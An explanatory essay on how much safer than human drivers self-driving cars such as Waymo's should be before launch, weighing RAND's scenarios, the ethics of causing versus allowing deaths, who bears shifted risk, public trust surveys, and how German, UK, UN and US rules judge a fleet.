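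That assumes cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early-launch scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late launch begins. If companies could make the same progress with simulations and supervised test cars, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths. Waymo seems to have made some of its progress this way, since Swiss Re's first study found far fewer claims against Waymo's cars after only 3.8 million miles.

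A regulator would also struggle to apply a 10% rule to deaths. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, a fleet that was 10% safer would need to drive about 12 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that its lower rate wasn't due to luck. Waymo would take about 60 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

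Kalra didn't recommend launching self-driving cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver. She warned that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her spouse was president of Nuro, an automated driving company, when the study came out. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced it.

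For Waymo, the choice between 10% and 75% matters less now. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes already exceeds the lower of RAND's two "nearly perfect" thresholds, although its reduction in deaths is still unproven. The debate is now about how fast such a fleet should grow. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who sees a "public health imperative" to expand driverless cars quickly. The neurosurgeon compares them to a treatment that works so well that doctors stop the trial early, because continuing to give anyone a placebo would be wrong.

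But driving software changes every few months, unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trial. Doctors also keep watching for side effects after a drug is approved. Someone who cares only about saving lives has to compare robotaxis with every other way of saving them. Zipper argues that many better ways to prevent fatal crashes exist, even if robotaxis turn out to be safer than human drivers.

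Counting deaths also doesn't justify leaving the flaw in place. Suppose the company needs six months to fix it. Stopping the whole fleet for that time would avoid half a death but allow five that the cars would have prevented, a net loss of 4.5 lives. Keeping the cars away from stopped school buses in the meantime would avoid most of that loss. California made a similar choice when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving in cities.

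### Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients who each need a different organ by killing a healthy visitor and using the visitor's organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. If running a fleet of self-driving cars is like killing the visitor, the lives it saves may not justify the deaths it causes.

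The comparison with the surgeon is weak, though. The surgeon picks a visitor who was in no danger and needs that person to die, while the company doesn't need anyone to die and nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. Suppose the risks of the ten prevented deaths and the new one are spread evenly over a city of a million people. Each person's yearly risk of death falls by ten in a million and rises by one in a million. Everyone is safer and so has a reason to agree to the fleet beforehand, but the visitor has no such reason to agree to the surgeon's plan.

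The distinction also gives odd results when applied to companies. A taxi firm that replaces its drivers with software was already causing some deaths through those drivers, so the switch reduces the harm it does. A start-up that never had drivers causes no deaths unless it enters the business. The distinction would therefore count against the start-up but not the taxi firm, even if both ran identical cars on the same streets and pedestrians had no reason to care which company's cars they were.

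The distinction between causing harm and allowing it matters even less for a regulator. A government allows harm whether it licenses human drivers or a driverless fleet, because both impose risks on other people, so it may as well choose the option that causes less harm.

The company's responsibility also differs from a driver's because its engineers can't use panic as an excuse. Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a person decides how to crash in the moment, under great stress, while a programmer may have settled the car's response months or years earlier.

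Goodall was writing about deliberate choices, such as whether to hit an oncoming bus or drive off a bridge. Most of the errors in Waymo's recalls weren't deliberate, because nobody at the company wanted the cars to pass school buses. But letting the cars continue to do so once Waymo knew about it would have been a deliberate choice.

The distinction between doing and allowing is most convincing once the flaw has been discovered. Before then, the one death is an accident that the company tried to avoid. Afterwards, the company knows that its own product will probably kill again, and saving ten lives elsewhere doesn't make that acceptable if it has a remedy. This is a strong reason to fix or restrict the cars quickly, though it does little to show that the company should never have launched them.

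People can be very averse to harm from safety products. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment in which people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People tended to choose the first, even though it was less likely to work.

Refusing the more protective vaccine could be reasonable if the disease is rare. That vaccine protects one more person in 100 but harms one in 10,000, so if the disease and the vaccine's harm are equally bad, it is better only when the chance of catching the disease is above 1%. At higher risks, people who refuse it accept more danger to avoid harm from something meant to protect them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. This may be why people get angrier about a crash by a car that its maker advertises as safe than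 about an ordinary crash.

### Who bears the new risk?

The argument that everyone gains depends on spreading the risk evenly. Suppose instead that the one death is always among the city's 1,000 road workers. Their yearly risk falls by ten in a million, like everyone else's, but that death adds 1,000 in a million. They have a good reason to object to being put in much more danger, even though the city as a whole is safer.

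In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a deliberately extreme case in which driverless cars replace all human drivers and US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He thinks the public would reject those cars despite the 30,000 lives saved each year.

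He is probably right that the public would be outraged, but that doesn't prove they should be. A better argument is that the change protects adults by sacrificing children, who never agreed to it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that how much risk a road user faces should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they took the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. Unlike a passenger who chooses to get into a robotaxi, a child on a crosswalk hasn't chosen the risk.

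A total could easily mask less extreme shifts in who is killed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine that road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If the starting total were 40,000, including the 7,522 pedestrians killed in 2022, pedestrian deaths would rise to about 15,000 and all other deaths would fall by 85%, to about 5,000. Three-quarters of the people killed would then be pedestrians.

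Software can shift risk in small ways too. A car that moves away from a truck on its left gets closer to a cyclist on its right. If engineers tune how far the car moves mainly to protect passengers, they make the passengers safer partly by putting the cyclist at more risk.

Waymo's record doesn't show such a shift for pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, since its reductions in injury crashes with both groups are larger than its overall reduction, but its figures don't separate out children or road workers. If road workers accounted for 1% of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes, we would expect about one crash with a road worker over all of Waymo's mileage. Doubling the risk to road workers would raise that to only about two.

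Some risks don't appear in crash records. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively linked any of them to an injury, but a blocked fire engine endangers people who are nowhere near the car.

Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That could mean its residents bear more than their share of the risk. But the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so robotaxis there would meet more fire engines even if they drove the same way everywhere. Dividing the incidents by the number of emergency calls in each district would help separate the two explanations.

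Koopman proposes replacing the single total with a list of minimum standards, all of which a fleet must meet however good its average safety record is. It should crash no more often than comparable human drivers, and it should be as good as a competent commercial driver at avoiding crashes, including those that other people start. It shouldn't substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group or do anything for which a human driver could lose their license.

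Koopman's approach protects groups whose added risk may not show up in a total, but strict minimums can lead to more deaths overall. In the invented case, a fleet that fails one standard has to stop, and nine more people die each year than if it had continued. Koopman accepts that society might save "not-quite-as-many lives" at first. His standard for defects covers only unresolved ones, so a fleet could keep running under restrictions while its maker fixes the problem.

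Human drivers shift risk onto others too, and Koopman and Widen concede that people make every kind of mistake on their list. Someone who buys a heavier car gains protection but makes crashes worse for pedestrians. Governments license 18-year-olds even though young drivers are more dangerous, and everyone else bears some of that risk. Pedestrians never consented to these risks. A fair test of a driverless fleet therefore has to compare how it spreads risk with how human drivers spread it now. Existing risks don't excuse new ones, but keeping human drivers is also a choice about who bears risk.

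License rules are also hard to apply to a fleet, because its record looks terrible if it counts as one driver but not if it counts as thousands. Waymo's 12 school bus citations in seven weeks would probably end a human driver's career. But the fleet got one citation per 2 million miles, and at that rate someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 150 years to get one.

Mileage is the right basis for comparing how often fleets and human drivers break the rule. For deciding whether to act, it makes more sense to treat the fleet as one driver, because all its cars share the same software.

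### How safe do people want driverless cars to be?

Most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, and most don't seem to trust them yet. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that US drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Drivers most often reported being concerned about a malfunction.

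In a 2025 survey of 888 people by the American Automobile Association, 13% trusted self-driving cars, 61% were afraid of them and 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that only about one in 14 had ridden in a driverless car.

People in Britain seem more open to the idea, at least in surveys. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, describes a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people that compared automated cars with a "competent and careful" human driver:

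| Safety of the automated car | Share willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than that driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The same people underestimated how dangerous ordinary driving is. On average, they guessed that about 11,400 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, when the real number was 29,711. Someone who thinks the roads are already fairly safe has less reason to accept a new kind of risk.

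The most detailed evidence is older and comes from Shariff and colleagues, who ran three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, which is the lowest safety threshold in RAND's study. That is a problem for RAND's early-launch scenario, because self-driving cars can't save lives unless people ride in them.

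One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes that would see a car 10% safer than average as more dangerous than driving themselves.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why people hold self-driving cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers, and some of the difference seems to be about the machine itself. In the third study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers then told some participants that most people wrongly think they are better than average. Those participants rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and accepted less safe human drivers, but they didn't clearly lower their standard for self-driving cars.

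The British and American results aren't directly comparable. A "slightly safer" car attracted over half of the British sample, even though it was compared with a careful driver, not an average one. The wording may explain much of the gap, because the British survey described levels of safety in words while the American one asked people to pick a number on a scale. All these answers are also about hypothetical cars, and people may act differently with real ones.

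Insurance Journal (2018) reported that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo calculates that its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver when measured by injury crashes, which is already above that range. Yet most Americans are still afraid of self-driving cars, so a good safety record evidently isn't enough to win trust, at least while few people have seen that record or taken a ride.

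In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman offers another explanation. He thinks people apply the slogan "safer than a human driver" to each crash in the news. If a person could have avoided that crash, the slogan looks false, whatever the average crash rate is.

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, published by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues in January 2026, reports three experiments that compared how people blame automated cars and human drivers in identical situations. People blamed the automated car more for the same illegal maneuver, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. For legal maneuvers, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. So people seem to give automated cars less freedom to break rules, but they don't blame them more for everything.

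When a person and a machine share the driving, studies conflict on which gets more blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) bases the finding in its title on scenarios shown to about 5,000 people. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a later study with the opposite result. Fully automated cars have no human driver to blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the car's user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

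*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favorably than regular drivers did. Koopman worries most about these two groups, who already bear much of the risk from human drivers.

Surveys show that a company that dismisses its cars' mistakes as rare exceptions is likely to lose public support and so save fewer lives than it could have, though they can't settle whether a machine's errors really are worse.

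### What the rules require

Governments haven't agreed on a single test either. Some rules measure the total, while others apply to particular errors and ignore the total.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving judged the technology mainly by total harm. It recommended a positive balance of risks, meaning that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers, but didn't settle how much less. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that companies usually measure this by deaths, but that a careful comparison should include injuries and check whether pedestrians and cyclists face more risk. The commission also set limits that apply regardless of total harm, such as a rule that a car must not choose whom to hit based on personal characteristics.

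The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a tougher comparison, a careful and competent human driver. Suraci calls the concept ambiguous, and whether a fleet passes can depend on how it is interpreted. If the standard applies to total deaths, the result depends on how much safer careful drivers are than average ones. Suppose average drivers would have caused 20 deaths where the fleet drives, and the fleet prevents ten of those but adds one, leaving 11. Careful drivers who are 40% safer than average would have caused 12, so the fleet passes. If they are 50% safer, they would have caused ten, so it fails. If the standard applies to each crash separately, the fleet fails in both cases, because no careful driver would have caused the added death.

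A United Nations rule from 2021 for automated lane keeping applies to individual collisions. The system must not cause any that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The rule judges what is preventable by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver, but gives no number for what is foreseeable. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, suggest one way to supply it:

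encounters per hour × share of encounters too extreme to plan for = chosen limit per hour

Suppose other cars cut in front of the system twice an hour, and the regulator allows at most one event per 10,000 hours that the system isn't designed to handle. The share of cut-ins it may be unable to handle is then 0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.00005, so it has to cope with all but the most extreme one in 20,000. To judge which cut-in crashes were preventable, the method simulates a skilled driver many times in the same situation, because even good drivers' reactions vary.

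The limit on which crashes count as foreseeable is still a political choice, and a stricter limit would include more of them. But closed lanes and stopped school buses are common enough that almost any sensible limit would cover them.

Newer UN rules combine both kinds of test. The January 2026 draft required automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Manufacturers also have to use simulations, test tracks and trials on real roads to show that their cars obey traffic rules, UN News reported when countries adopted the rules in June.

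The UN adopted two regulations, but that doesn't mean every country now applies them. One is Regulation No. 185, a set of common rules for approving vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The other, the global regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed both but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they don't definitively validate the technology.

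The total number of crashes mostly doesn't matter under US defect law. NHTSA can demand a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen write that the agency hasn't historically considered a vehicle's overall effect on safety. Cruise, for example, had to recall cars that, according to its own data, braked unexpectedly less often than human drivers do.

Another recall involved a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Suppose a study found that rolling stops prevented more rear-end crashes than they caused at junctions. Koopman and Widen think people would still see the system as an unreasonable risk, because it breaks the law by design and might one day miss a pedestrian.

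ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable under society's moral concepts, but it doesn't settle which risks those are. In practice, companies following the standard check each hazard separately and don't have to add up the risks. UL 4600, a newer standard written for automated vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up.

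The table applies each rule to the fleet that prevents ten deaths and causes one.

| Rule | What it measures | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's ethics commission, 2017 | All harm, compared with human drivers | Passes, with nine fewer deaths |
| UK Act, 2024 | Either all harm or each crash, compared with a careful driver | Depends on the reading |
| UN lane-keeping rule, 2021 | Collisions that the system causes and a skilled driver would avoid | Fails if the situation was foreseeable |
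| UN draft global regulation, 2026 | Unreasonable risks, and driving compared with a careful human | Probably fails until the company fixes the flaw |
| US defect law | Particular flaws, whatever the total | The company has to recall the cars |

A rule that covers only particular flaws can also be too lenient. Suppose another fleet causes 11 deaths where human drivers would have caused ten, and the 11 crashes have nothing in common. This fleet would fail Germany's test, but NHTSA would have no specific defect to recall. Koopman points out that recalls are never issued because "this car crashes more than others, and we don't know why." To catch both fleets, regulators need one rule for the total and another for particular flaws, and the first works only if companies have to publish their mileage.
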